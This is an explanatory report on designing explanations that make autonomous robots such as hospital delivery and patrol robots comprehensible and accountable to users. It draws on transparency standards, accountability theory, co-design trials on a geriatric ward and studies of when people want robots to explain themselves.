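# Making autonomous robots comprehensible and accountable to their users: the user-centred design of explanations

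## What it means for a robot to be comprehensible and accountable

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own physical actions without step-by-step human control. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, self-driving cars and the carts that carry medicines around hospitals, though they vary widely in how much they choose. Because of this autonomy, people nearby often cannot tell what a robot is doing, and when it does harm, it may be unclear who should answer for it. A robot is comprehensible when its users can tell what it is doing and why, and can predict what it will do next. It is accountable when someone can explain its conduct and an identifiable person or organisation must answer for it. Explanations help with both, and user-centred design develops them by starting from the people who need them.

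Suppose a delivery robot is carrying medicines along a hospital corridor to a ward. Halfway down, it stops, turns round and leaves. A nurse waiting for the medicines asks why.

Seeing what a robot does, understanding why, and predicting what it will do next are different things, and people can do one without the others. For example, a nurse waiting for medicines might see the delivery robot turn back in the corridor. A bed may have blocked its way, in which case it is going round by another lift and the medicines will be a few minutes late. Its battery may have run low, so that it has to charge for an hour first. Or the pharmacy may have cancelled the order, and nothing is coming. The robot's movement looks the same in each case. A night nurse who has noticed that the robot always turns back while the cleaners are at work can predict it very well without knowing the reason. A colleague who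 knows about the bed may still not know whether the robot will wait nearby or try another route.

People ask robots what they are doing more often than they ask each other. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, attribute this to the lack of a shared body, background knowledge and context. In their example, someone asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink and it heads for the pantry, not the refrigerator. If the user asks "What are you doing?", the robot can answer that it is fetching a drink from the pantry. If the user asks "How will that work?", it can answer that it will pour the warm drink over ice. "Why?" is ambiguous, because the user may want to know either what led to the action or what it is for. The robot might answer in the first sense that the user's brother drank the cold one this morning, or in the second that it is saving the cold one for when the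 user goes out later.

Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, sort what a machine can communicate along similar lines. At the lowest level it shows its current state, as an error alert does. At the next it explains its reasoning, as when a driving assistant explains in bad weather why it is adapting its help. At the highest it shows its intentions, as when a cleaning robot projects its coming path. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an older military scheme with slightly different levels. In a later summary by Chen, Barnes and colleagues, the bottom level includes the machine's plans, and the top level its projected outcomes. So it is not settled whether "I am going to the other lift" belongs with what the robot is doing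 or with what it will do next, though the distinction is unlikely to matter to the nurse.

Roboticists also use the word "legible", which is narrower than "comprehensible". *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) defines legibility as how far an observer can correctly interpret the robot's message, and distinguishes it from intuitiveness, which is how easy the message seems to someone without prior instruction. The nurse may correctly interpret an amber arrow that flashes before the robot turns round, but still not know where her medicines went.

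### Transparency, explainability and mental models

To work out why the robot moved, the nurse needs information that she cannot see. Supplying that information is usually called transparency, but people use the term loosely. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, more than any other principle, and they complain that each set defines it differently and vaguely. For instance, the Principles of Robotics from Britain's engineering research council ask only that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent", meaning that users should know they are dealing with a manufactured thing. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016), in *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, object that technical documentation on a website could satisfy this wording, leaving users to find, read and understand it. They want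 the robot itself to report its goals, progress, sensor inputs and reliability in real time and in a form people can follow.

Winfield and colleagues needed a testable definition of transparency to describe the draft of IEEE 7001, an engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a person with a stake in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and presented at a level of detail and in a form that are meaningful to the recipient.

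Each of those conditions can fail separately. Suppose the robot's screen reads "routine rerouting" when the robot has lost track of where it is. The message is calm and easy to read, but it doesn't make the robot transparent because it isn't honest. Now suppose the screen shows laser-scanner readings and the route planner's internal scores. This information is honest and concerns the causes of the robot's behaviour, but the nurse can't use it as an engineer could, so the robot is transparent only to the engineer.

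Explainability, in the same draft, is transparency that reaches people who are not experts. More exactly, it is the extent to which they have access to the system's internal state and decision-making. "A bed is blocking the corridor, so I am taking the other lift" would count. It would not make the robot wholly transparent, and Winfield and colleagues warn that explanations in general need not: the sentence leaves out, for one thing, why the robot didn't simply wait for someone to move the bed. Nor does everything have to come out of the robot's loudspeaker. The draft mentions designers on purpose, and a good manual or a record of development decisions can also inform someone. (It then sets graded levels of transparency for five groups, from users to accident investigators.)

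Nurses may not want to know about a robot's "internal state". In *Breaching the Future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) describe two workshops in which they showed 32 people scenes from an automated house, first cheerful and then disastrous. The owner is baffled when his windows open for no reason he can see. One participant remarked that people already live in houses they don't understand, unless they know what goes on inside a gas boiler. Another replied that people do understand the thermostat. From exchanges like this, Nilsson and colleagues conclude that people want to know a machine's motives and reasons but have no practical need to know its inner workings. The participants were university staff and visitors to a technology festival discussing a fictional house, so the study can't show what hospital staff want, though it would be surprising if nurses were more interested in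 a machine's inner workings.

An explanation works by changing the nurse's mental model, the picture of the robot's behaviour that she uses to predict what it will do. With a good enough model, she can handle cases she has never seen. Winfield and colleagues imagine a care robot that can answer both "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if I fell down?" The second answer prepares the user for an event that may never happen.

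The same model also determines how much the robot has to explain. Li and colleagues argue that people who know a task well can infer the machine's intent from small cues, while newcomers need its reasoning or plans spelled out. A nurse with six months on the ward might need only the robot's indicator light, while an agency nurse on her first shift needs a sentence of explanation. Sakai and Nagai add that a robot must estimate what its user expects, because no one could take in a full account of everything it does. Whether a robot is comprehensible therefore depends on who is using it and what they already know. Li and colleagues also argue that information alone doesn't guarantee understanding, since timing, attention and the demands of the task matter too.

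A user's wrong model of a robot can be dangerous whether it leads them to trust the robot too little or too much. Theodorou and colleagues describe a robot that gives health care to elderly people. Some fear it and keep it away, so they may not get the treatment they need in time. Others trust it so much that they keep using it after it has malfunctioned. Both groups lack calibrated trust, which means relying on the robot when it is right and not when it is wrong.

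### Two meanings of "accountable"

In research on computing, "accountable" has a specialised meaning, which Dourish and Button (1998), in *On "Technomethodology"*, took from ethnomethodology. Harold Garfinkel began this branch of sociology in the 1950s to study how people make their everyday activities recognisable to one another. An action is accountable in this sense when it is "observable and reportable", meaning that others can see and say what it is. For example, "hello" works as a greeting because of where the speaker places it in a conversation. Elsewhere it can be a request for attention or a howl of derision, and listeners usually know which. Dourish and Button add in a footnote that this sense of the word has nothing to do with holding anyone accountable, a confusion they had often met.

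Dourish and Button think that most software is not accountable in this way, and they use file copying as an example. Someone drags files onto a folder, a progress bar fills to 40 per cent, and the copying fails. The folder's icon concealed that it was on another machine across a network. The computer may have written 40 per cent of the files to the distant disk, or only read that share from the near one, or moved every file 40 per cent of the way. The user can't tell which, and so can't sensibly decide what to do next. Separate icons for near and distant folders wouldn't solve the problem, because network traffic, distance and file types differ from one copy to the next. Dourish and Button propose that the system should show an "account" of its own activity as it goes. This would be a simplified model of the stages that the data pass through, showing where the progress bar takes its reading.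 It would give the user cues to what the system is doing, why, and what it is likely to do next.

The account that Button and Dourish (1996) describe in *Technomethodology* is different from a mental model. The system offers the account, and the user may build a mental model partly from it. Button and Dourish also insist on a causal connection between the account and the behaviour it represents, so that the two continue to match. Designers can't write the account in advance, because it depends on circumstances that arise only in use. If a delivery robot relies on a prewritten message such as "obstacle detected", the nurse gets the same message for the bed, a dropped glove and a patient lying on the floor, but would act differently in each case.

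Nilsson and colleagues' workshop participants wanted an automated house to explain its actions before or while it acted, rather than afterwards. They also wanted its behaviour to suit the setting and serve the interests of the people who live there, which Nilsson and colleagues call social accountability. Making behaviour intelligible doesn't ensure this. A resident can understand that a window opened because the room was hot and still object because nobody is at home. Similarly, a nurse might understand that a robot left because another department's order outranked hers, and still think it outrageous.

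What she can do with her outrage depends on accountability in the sense that lawyers and scholars of government use. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which was written about the European Union, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. These can be fines, disciplinary measures or bad publicity. Bovens also counts ombudsmen as forums, though many have no formal power to punish. Consequences need not follow in every case, but he argues that unless they are possible, the actor is merely providing information. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into much the same steps, and quotes a description by Olsen that starts with "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility",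 which can be the hard part with a robot.

Suppose the medicines came late and a patient suffered as a result. The actor might be the hospital or the manufacturer, and the forum a court, a regulator or the hospital's own incident panel. The robot can't be the actor, at least on this definition, because Bovens's actors are people and organisations, and a delivery cart can't face consequences. "An accountable robot" is therefore shorthand for a robot whose conduct some person or organisation must answer for. Handing a job to a machine can easily leave no one to answer for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) returns to co-author Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 warning that accountability erodes as society delegates consequential functions to computers.

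A robot can be accountable in Dourish and Button's sense but not in Bovens's. The delivery robot might announce the blocked corridor, its new route and a truthful arrival time, and every nurse on the ward might understand it. But if the patient then came to harm, the hospital could blame the manufacturer and the manufacturer could blame the firm that mapped the building, with no contract or rule obliging any of them to explain. The reverse is also possible. A robot that announces nothing might confuse the staff every day and leave the nurse not knowing where her medicines are, even though the hospital has named a director who must answer for the robot, keeps a decision log (a time-stamped record of what the robot sensed, decided and did) and has a regulator who can question the director and fine the hospital.

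Winfield and colleagues state that accountability is impossible without adequate transparency. The mute robot can still meet this condition if its log gives the regulator's investigators the information they need, even if no one on the ward can read it. According to Bovens, openness can give a forum facts, but there is no accountability until a particular forum scrutinises them. It is clearer to call a robot comprehensible when people can make sense of it as it acts, and to keep "accountable" for cases where someone must answer for what it does.

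### The user-centred design cycle

In user-centred design, a team studies users, states their needs, builds a prototype and tests it with them, repeating the cycle until the design meets those needs. The standard description is ISO 9241-210, part of the International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which ISO reviewed in 2025 and left in force. It uses the term "human-centred" to include people who are affected by a system but don't use it, though according to the standard the two terms often mean the same in practice. The standard covers interactive systems in general, from websites to vending machines, so the hospital details below illustrate how a team might apply it to the robot's explanations.

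1. The team studies the context of use, which means the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings. It writes up profiles of the user groups and scenarios of how things go at present. ISO counts as users the people who operate or maintain a system as well as those who rely on its output, so the porter who loads the robot and the technician who repairs it belong here along with the nurse. A patient in the corridor is at least a stakeholder.
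2. From the needs it has found, the team derives requirements. One might be that a nurse who sees the robot turn back can tell within a few seconds whether to wait or to fetch the medicines herself.
3. The team produces a design, at first roughly and later in detail. ISO accepts a sketch as a prototype. Here it could be a card with a message written on it, which someone holds up at the right moment.
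4. The team evaluates the design against the requirements, with users, through usability tests, field reports and surveys, and goes on monitoring it after the robot enters service.

Then the team returns to whichever step the results cast doubt on. ISO's reason for this repetition is that nobody can specify every detail of an interaction at the outset, and many needs emerge only when people see a possible solution. Nurses might say in interviews that they want to know the reason, then realise on seeing the card that they mainly wanted an arrival time. ISO also asks teams to involve users throughout, whether by helping with the design, supplying information or judging the results. Involving users as designers, and not only as test subjects, is called participatory design.

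Explanations are unusual things to put through this cycle because the team ends up with a method for producing sentences or signals in situations it has not foreseen, rather than a finished object such as a door handle. This is Dourish and Button's point about accounts again. The team can use the card with the message to test the wording, but not to test whether the robot can tell a bed from a glove, so at some stage the prototype has to draw on what the robot senses and decides.

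The team has to study users' existing beliefs about the robot as well as their tasks, because an explanation is useful only where it corrects or extends a belief. Testing has to check those beliefs again after users receive the explanation. ISO defines usability by effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. For the nurse, effectiveness would mean choosing correctly between waiting and fetching, which she could fail to do even if she liked the message.

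The most serious difference is that users can judge whether an explanation is clear, well timed and welcome, but not whether it is faithful. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the action, and users can't see those factors. "Routine rerouting" might please people in every round of tests, and the team would then keep refining a false explanation. Teams can be tempted to accept this, because, as Theodorou and colleagues note, more transparency may make some robots, such as companions for children, less useful. The demand for honesty therefore has to come from outside the user study, as it does in the IEEE draft, and engineers have to check explanations against the robot's own workings. Accident investigators also have an interest in faithful explanations, but a team that studies only the ward will probably never meet them.

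*Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, Krivic and Canal, 2024) starts from the premise that autonomous systems must be comprehensible and accountable to their users. It brings user-centred design into route planning for robots that move among people, so that a robot plans explanations to suit each person's likely preferences at the same time as it plans its movements. Such explanations would help a nurse who meets the robot in a corridor, but a hospital that expects questions from a regulator would also have to store the robot's reasons and decide who will defend them.

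## Finding out what users need explained

Few nurses have worked with a robot, so a team that asks them what a robot should explain will mostly get guesses. *Co-designing Explainable Robots* (Gebellí, Ros and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-stage form of participatory design in which staff first spend time with a crude robot on their own ward. Three of the paper's four authors worked for PAL Robotics, the Barcelona company that makes the robot.

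1. The team gathers information. It watches people at work, interviews them and runs focus groups, partly to find out whether a robot would be any use to them at all.
2. The team designs with users on site. It tries a rough prototype on several tasks, then works out with users how they and the robot will communicate, and only then develops the robot's autonomous behaviour.
3. People who took no part in the design evaluate the result, for instance through questionnaires about their satisfaction, their trust or their mental model of the robot.

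Roboticists more often build a working robot and add explanations afterwards. Gebellí and colleagues want users to settle the interface first, while a researcher drives the robot by remote control. Changing the robot's behaviour takes almost no work at that stage, since the researcher can simply drive differently. Engineers also learn early what information the finished robot will have to supply. If nurses want to see the picture that set off an alarm, the software has to pick out that picture and send it to them.

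### A trial on a geriatric ward

Gebellí and colleagues tried the method at an intermediate care centre in Spain, on a ward where elderly patients stay for weeks or months. After talking to managers, the head nurse, a geriatrician and nursing staff, they drove a prototype around the ward for 4 hours a day on 7 days, covering the morning, afternoon and night shifts. They tested four tasks: delivering things, connecting video calls between staff and patients, looking into rooms remotely, and patrolling for hazards. Gebellí and Ros (2025), in *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots*, describe the whole ten-month project and report that staff were so busy that the researchers mostly followed them around with the robot, looking for moments when it could help.

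Deliveries had seemed a good idea until staff tried them. Most patients couldn't reach the robot to pick anything up, and telling it where to go and then waiting for it took longer than carrying the item. Staff and researchers settled on patrolling. The robot would go round the rooms staff had selected and send an alarm to their phones if it found someone on the floor. For the most vulnerable patients, it would also report an empty bed or a closed door. Gebellí and Ros had limited the choice, however, by selecting the robot before the project began and requiring a task that it could do without a driver and that engineers could develop in five months.

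Staff then tried out the alarms. They confirmed that a picture of what the robot had detected helped them decide whether to go to the room or dismiss the alarm. They asked for the phone notification to include the location, and for the robot to stay in front of the room with its lights flashing. They also wanted a different sound for each kind of alarm, so that they could tell what had happened without unlocking the phone. Most of these requests were about what had happened and where, and hardly any were about why the robot did something, which is what research on explanation usually studies.

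### The interaction table

Gebellí and colleagues use an "interaction table" to keep track of what might confuse people. Each row describes one situation from the viewpoint of one type of stakeholder. The first two columns name the stakeholder and the situation, and the third gives the situation's probability from 0 to 5. The next column lists the interaction issues, preferably as questions the person might ask, and is followed by a score from 0 to 5 for their severity. A "critical level" combines probability and severity. The last column lists three kinds of measures to reduce the confusion: information people get before they use the robot, such as a manual or training; signals that make the robot easier to follow during use; and further explanation on request.

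The two entries below are invented, and the table is turned on its side to fit them.

| Column | Invented entry A | Invented entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | Nurse waiting for medicines | Patient |
| Situation | The robot turns back in the corridor | The robot enters the patient's room at night |
| Probability | 4 | 2 |
| Issues | "Is it coming back? Should I fetch them myself?" | "Who is that? Why is it looking at me?" |
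| Severity | 3 | 5 |
| Critical level (mean) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Critical level (maximum) | 4 | 5 |
| Measures before use | Training on why the robot turns back | A nurse mentions the patrol at bedtime |
| Measures during use | A message with the reason and a new arrival time | A soft sound at the door and a dimmed screen |
| Measures on request | The new route, shown on the nurse's phone | A nurse explains when the patient rings |

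Gebellí and colleagues recommend using the mean for the critical level, but say that another function, such as the maximum, may suit some applications better. With the mean, the two entries tie at 3.5. With the maximum, the night visit comes first, by 5 to 4. If the team multiplied the scores, as engineers often do with risks, the corridor would come first, by 12 to 10. The choice of formula matters because a team rarely has time to test every row on site, so a rare but frightening situation ranked in the middle of the list may never be tested. On the geriatric ward, the researchers wrote 37 rows for the nursing staff alone and used the critical level to decide which to test with them.

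The maximum also has a flaw. A situation that happens constantly and confuses nobody scores 5 for probability and 0 for severity, so the maximum ranks it level with the night visit. A team worried about rare, serious confusion would do better to sort by severity first and use probability to break ties. The team would also have to agree on what severity means. Gebellí and colleagues define it as how badly people fail to understand the situation, not how much harm could follow. By that definition, a harmless flashing light that baffles every visitor could score higher than a slight misunderstanding about whether the robot has called for help, which could be dangerous.

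They print one of their real rows, in which the robot reports a fall but the person is sitting in a chair or wheelchair. Both scores are 3. Before use, staff get documentation and a little training on what the robot can and can't detect. During use, their phones sound insistently and then show the picture, the part of it that set off the alarm, the reason ("person on floor") and a colour for the robot's confidence. Under "on request" the researchers wrote that nothing was required, since they thought nurses wouldn't want to know more. (They also offer the table as a way of writing the transparency specification described in IEEE 7001.)

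### The robot in service

Gebellí and Ros later checked that guess. In a deployment they reported in 2025, the robot patrolled the ward without a driver for five weeks and, after a three-week break, for two more. It made 7,656 room inspections, and 31 nurses and nursing assistants took part in the study. After an alarm, staff could press a button on their phones for more explanation. They did so after 34 of the 270 alarms about the robot's own failures, mostly when it had got stuck, and after one of the 87 alarms about falls, empty beds and closed doors. One participant was equally content with or without an explanation of these alarms.

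The researchers' guess therefore looks right, at least for this ward. Gebellí and Ros conclude that people ask for explanations mainly when they have to do something about the robot. That is plausible, though the alarms about patients already came with a picture, so people may not have needed to press the button for an explanation.

Members of the same group have since worked on producing the explanations, though their two projects add little to what the work on the ward had already shown about users' needs. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, built software that shortens an explanation when the user has heard part of it before. They tried it on simulated conversations, using questions inspired by tests with real robots, such as "Why is the robot blocked?", and had yet to study its effect on users. Love, Gebellí and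 colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, built a system that passes each question to whichever of several explanation programs suits it best. They recommend co-design as one way to find out which explanations a robot needs to give, but their own test used a home robot and measured whether its explanations were correct and how long they took to produce.

### Scenarios and collections of questions

Putting a robot on a ward for a week is expensive. One cheaper way to find out what people want explained is to show them a story. Nilsson and colleagues did this in the home-systems study described earlier, because people find it hard to state expectations that they take for granted. They borrowed the "breaching experiment" from Garfinkel, who disturbed ordinary situations to reveal their unspoken rules. Participants liked the automated house at first and dismissed its faults as teething troubles, but they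 objected when they began to imagine it in their own homes.

Many of these objections were about whose interests the house served. In one scene, it sends the owner's car away for recycling and replaces it. A participant wanted to know who was behind the decision and whether they just wanted to sell cars. Another imagined a house that orders a spare washing machine part from a supplier who suits the manufacturer better than the owner. Nilsson and colleagues conclude that people need to know whom the system is acting for, its motive (such as keeping the house at a comfortable temperature), and its reason for a particular step (such as opening a window to let in cool air).

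An interaction table could easily miss this, because its rows start from moments when the robot's behaviour is puzzling. A patient may not be puzzled when a patrol robot enters the room and points a camera at the bed, but might still want to know who receives the picture. On the geriatric ward, the system sent the picture only to the phones of authorised staff when there was an alarm and didn't store it, but a patient couldn't tell that by looking at the robot.

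Another approach is to collect the questions that people would ask a robot. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, recruited 100 people online and showed them short videos of robots doing housework, along with written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. Participants wrote the questions they would want to ask and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. This produced 1,893 usable questions, which Wachowiak sorted into 12 categories.

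The largest category of questions, at 21.4 per cent, concerned details of the task, such as what the robot had put in the salad. Questions about what else the robot could do made up 12.6 per cent, and those about how well the task had gone made up 10.7 per cent. "Why" questions came fourth, at 9.8 per cent. Only 2.7 per cent concerned technical details, which fits Nilsson and colleagues' finding that people have little interest in inner workings.

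Ranking the categories by importance rating gives a different order. Questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, were only 6.1 per cent of the total but had the highest average rating, 4.01. "Why" questions averaged 3.58, second from the bottom. A team that only counted questions would neglect potential problems, much as the mean can hide the night visit in the interaction table. But the team shouldn't rely too heavily on the ratings either, because people rated only the questions they had thought of themselves, and every category averaged above 3.5. The standard deviation in how generously participants scored was 0.58 points, more than the 0.43-point gap between potential problems and "why".

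"Why" did badly here, although Nilsson and colleagues' participants were keen on motives and reasons. The material probably explains much of the difference. The house in the workshops did things its owner hated, while the robots in the videos mostly folded the washing and cooked the shrimp without incident. Wachowiak and colleagues say they would like to add videos of robots making mistakes. The findings from the geriatric ward also fit this interpretation, since nearly all the requests for explanation there followed a failure.

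The questions also depended on what people had already seen and what they knew about robots. Details of the task made up 36 per cent of the questions about written reports but only 16 per cent of those about videos, because viewers could see the details. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that someone who comes back to a robot after it has finished its work is like the readers, while someone working beside it is closer to the viewers. A nurse starting her shift may therefore need a different explanation from a nurse who watched the robot work. People with little experience of robots asked more about plain facts, such as the state of the surroundings, which made up 9.8 per cent of their questions and 3.1 per cent of those from more experienced people. The more experienced people asked more about potential problems.

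Such a collection covers far more situations than a week on a ward can, and engineers can use it to work out what a robot has to record to answer truthfully. Its weakness is that the participants had to come up with questions about robots they would never encounter, so nobody knows how many they would have bothered to ask at home.

### When people ask for the wrong thing

All these methods rely to some extent on what people say they want, which may not be what helps them. Gebellí and colleagues accept this, having found that managers misjudged what nurses needed and that nurses sometimes misjudged it too, as the deliveries showed. They address the problem by letting people try each idea in their normal work before anyone builds it fully.

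This answer works well for choosing tasks. No interview would have revealed so quickly that patients couldn't reach the tray. But people who weren't involved in the design don't automatically learn such lessons. Only two of the 31 staff in the later deployment had been actively involved, and one participant still thought it would be great if the robot delivered medicines.

Trying a prototype is less good at exposing gaps in people's understanding. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first five weeks of the deployment, when staff answered questions about how the robot worked and rated how well they understood each point. On points they had no way of learning, their confidence rose the longer they used the system (a correlation of 0.30), while their accuracy fell (−0.40). The researchers think staff formed wrong beliefs early on that nothing in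 their work corrected. Yet the interface design on the same ward had ended when staff approved it as intuitive and understandable, a judgement of how well they felt they understood it.

One of those points was how the robot detects a closed door. It tries to plan a route into the room and reports that the door is closed if it can't find one, so a trolley left in an open doorway could set off the alarm. Staff marked 40 of the 68 closed-door alarms as false, although some of them had recorded the early ones the wrong way round. A nurse who knew how the robot detected doors could guess what had happened and move the trolley, but one who didn't would have no particular reason to ask. Staff requested an explanation of a closed-door alarm once in the whole deployment. Here users do have a practical use for knowing a little about how the robot works, even if they might say otherwise in a workshop.

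A remotely driven prototype also hides the robot's own failures. In service, the robot needed help with navigation 225 times, and some of its internal faults appeared only when it patrolled for longer than it had in the laboratory. Staff would have seen fewer of these problems with a researcher at the controls, so any probabilities a team enters in the table at that stage are rough guesses. Gebellí and Ros kept making changes once the robot was running by itself. Staff complained that its screen was too bright at night and said it should greet patients before entering, so the researchers dimmed the screen and added a short sound at the door.

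The objection therefore has some force even against a method that tests everything in use. Staff revised what they wanted the robot to do once they had used it, but they kept some mistaken beliefs about how it works. To find those beliefs, a team has to ask staff during the trial what they expect the robot to do next, and note where they are wrong.

### Managers, patients and visitors

Participants in co-design don't all want the same thing. On the geriatric ward, managers were interested in explanations after the event so that they could trace incidents, while nursing staff would rather have had a robot that worked better. The researchers explained the technical limits and left the decision to the hospital's existing hierarchy. That was reasonable for outsiders, but it means co-design doesn't necessarily give the people who work with the robot the final decision.

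Patients had less say than either. All 37 rows were for nursing staff, although Gebellí and colleagues write that patients should have rows too. Gebellí and Ros acknowledge that they didn't formally include patients in the process, and they learned about patients' views largely from staff. Several patients said they felt accompanied, one didn't want the robot in the room, and some missed it on days when it hadn't come. Yet all 14 of the robot's fall alarms were false, and when three patients did fall, it was idle or in another room. Gebellí and Ros call the patients' reassurance a possible placebo effect. It is also uncalibrated trust, and a patient who believes the robot will notice a fall might be readier to get out of bed alone.

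Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) said that patients, as well as staff, need clear guidance on how a robot works and what it is for. One thought that some patients might be afraid of a medicine cart that moves by itself. Another wanted to know who would be liable if a robot malfunctioned and hurt a child: the manufacturer, the hospital, the therapist in charge or the programmer. These comments are useful, but the caregivers are speaking for patients and may well misjudge their needs, as managers can misjudge those of nurses. *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), a co-design project across several healthcare sites, at least treats patients as users. One of its designs, a robot that hands out medical kits in an emergency department, has a display for patients.

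Gebellí and colleagues suggest starting with the main users and adding the others in later rounds. This is practical on a busy ward, but they also say the interface should be nearly final by the end of the second step, so people who join later can change less of it. Visitors may never join. Families on the ward often asked, usually as a joke, whether the robot cleaned the floors or brought the food. Visitors have no training or phone app, so anything the hospital wants them to know has to be visible on the robot, perhaps as a sign saying that it is looking for people who have fallen.

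## Deciding when to explain and what to say

A team that has studied its users knows roughly which situations will confuse them. The robot still has to recognise those situations and choose a few facts to explain from everything it has sensed and planned. If it explains every move, people may have stopped listening by the time it mentions something they need to know.

### When people want an explanation

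For *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues showed 186 people 16 videos of robots and asked whether and how each robot should communicate afterwards. The videos, listed in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses*, cover seven kinds of situation: the robot succeeds, makes an error, is unable to do the job, does it poorly, breaks a social norm, is uncertain, or meets something unforeseen. Explaining why was one of the two best-rated responses in every situation except success. Other responses, such as apologising or asking for help, suited far fewer situations.

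That exception fits the low ranking of "why" among the household questions that Wachowiak and colleagues published the following year, because the robots in that study mostly succeeded. The participants' tasks also differed, and approving an explanation on a list is easier than thinking to ask for one.

The explanation people want can depend on what the robot did. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) describes an online experiment in which 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The six versions of the failure differed in what the arm did and whether the robot shook its head, and participants wanted an explanation in all of them. They wanted to know why the robot had disobeyed if it shook its head without moving its arm, and what it was trying to do if its arm kept moving.

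A robot can't easily sort its own conduct into these categories, because a robot that knew it was about to make an error would presumably not make it. Surprise is a more general signal. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) tested it with 33 students, doctoral researchers and academics. Participants saw a picture of a robot in a kitchen and read at least three of six scenarios in which the robot had a household job and did something odd. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said, yes or no, whether they would like an explanation.

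Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of a yes by 3.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. In the fitted model, they are 0.22 × 3.30ˢ, where s is the surprise rating. The main figures below assume that Wang and colleagues used the ratings as participants gave them, from 1 to 5. The last column assumes they shifted the scale to start at 0.

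| Surprise rating | Odds of wanting an explanation | Probability | Probability if the scale started at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not at all surprised) | 0.73 | 42% | 18% |
| 3 | 7.9 | 89% | 71% |
| 5 (extremely surprised) | 86 | 99% | 96% |

The odds that people wanted an explanation more than tripled with each extra point. Wang and colleagues write that people were more than three times as likely to want one, but the probability did not triple. With the 1-to-5 coding, going from 1 to 2 raises the probability from 42 to 71 per cent, and going from 4 to 5 raises it only from 96 to 99 per cent.

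The direction of the result is believable, but the exact numbers deserve little weight. There were few participants, all from academic institutions, and 70 per cent were aged 25 to 34. They gave between three and four responses each on average, and the analysis appears to treat all 120 responses as independent, so someone who always says yes counts several times. This probably makes the confidence interval too narrow. Every scenario also contained an action chosen to be unexpected, so the bottom of the scale describes people who weren't surprised by an odd action, not people watching a robot do its usual work. Saying yes in a questionnaire has no drawback for the participant, whereas a real explanation interrupts whatever the person is doing.

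### Waiting to be asked

The simplest way to avoid unwanted interruptions is to explain only on request. But staff on the geriatric ward rarely pressed the button for more explanation. People may hold back even when they are curious, so a lack of requests is weak evidence that nobody is confused. In *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* (Stange and Kopp, 2023), participants hesitated to ask a social robot for explanations even though the researchers had told them to.

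A robot might look for signs of confusion instead. According to STAI CDT's *Lennart Wachowiak contributes to IEEE and Springer journals* (2025), a news item from a doctoral training centre, Wachowiak trained software to do this from people's eye movements in a virtual cooking game. Players looked more at their artificial partner when it made a mistake, and looked around the kitchen when they didn't know what to do next. The difference is useful because only the partner's mistake calls for an explanation of the partner. However, the software needs new training data for each setting. In work presented in 2024, Wachowiak also tried general-purpose vision-language models, which need no such training, but they were poor at judging when to explain. Newer models may well do better.

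There is also a case for explaining problems before they happen. In *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), participants found explanations more understandable and timely when the robot predicted a problem than when it explained a failure afterwards. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction* (Nair, Rossi and Rossi), 85 people judged a robot folding and moving clothes. Short explanations given as the robot worked scored highest for transparency, and detailed ones given when its plan changed came second. A change of plan is an attractive time to explain because the robot can always detect it, whereas it can only infer what the user is thinking.

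### BDI agents and a simple test for surprise

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into two algorithms for a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. (Wang and colleagues treat desires and goals as the same thing, because their robot adopts every desire as a goal.) The agent has a library of plans, each with three parts:

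- a trigger, such as a new order from the user
- a context condition, which must be true according to the agent's beliefs
- a body, which is a list of steps.

When a trigger occurs, the agent looks for a plan whose condition holds and commits to it. A step in the plan's body can be a single action or a smaller plan with its own condition, so intentions can nest.

In their main example, a user asks a kitchen robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is nearer the table, so the user expects it to go there first. Instead, it goes to the dishwasher and opens the door. The request has triggered the robot's plan for storing used cups, which includes a smaller plan for opening the dishwasher if the door is closed. The robot believes the door is closed, so it commits to going to the dishwasher and opening it.

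The first algorithm decides whether to explain the robot's next action. For every action, the robot keeps a set of actions the user expects to come next. If the next action isn't in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set, assuming the user now expects it. For example, the user might expect the robot to go to the table after taking an order to clear it. If the robot goes to the dishwasher instead, it explains this the first time but not the next.

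If the sets start empty, the robot explains every pair of actions the first time it occurs, so it could give too many explanations at first. Designers can avoid this by adding obvious pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it. They can also keep separate sets for different people, since a user who gave an order knows more about what the robot will do than someone who has just walked in.

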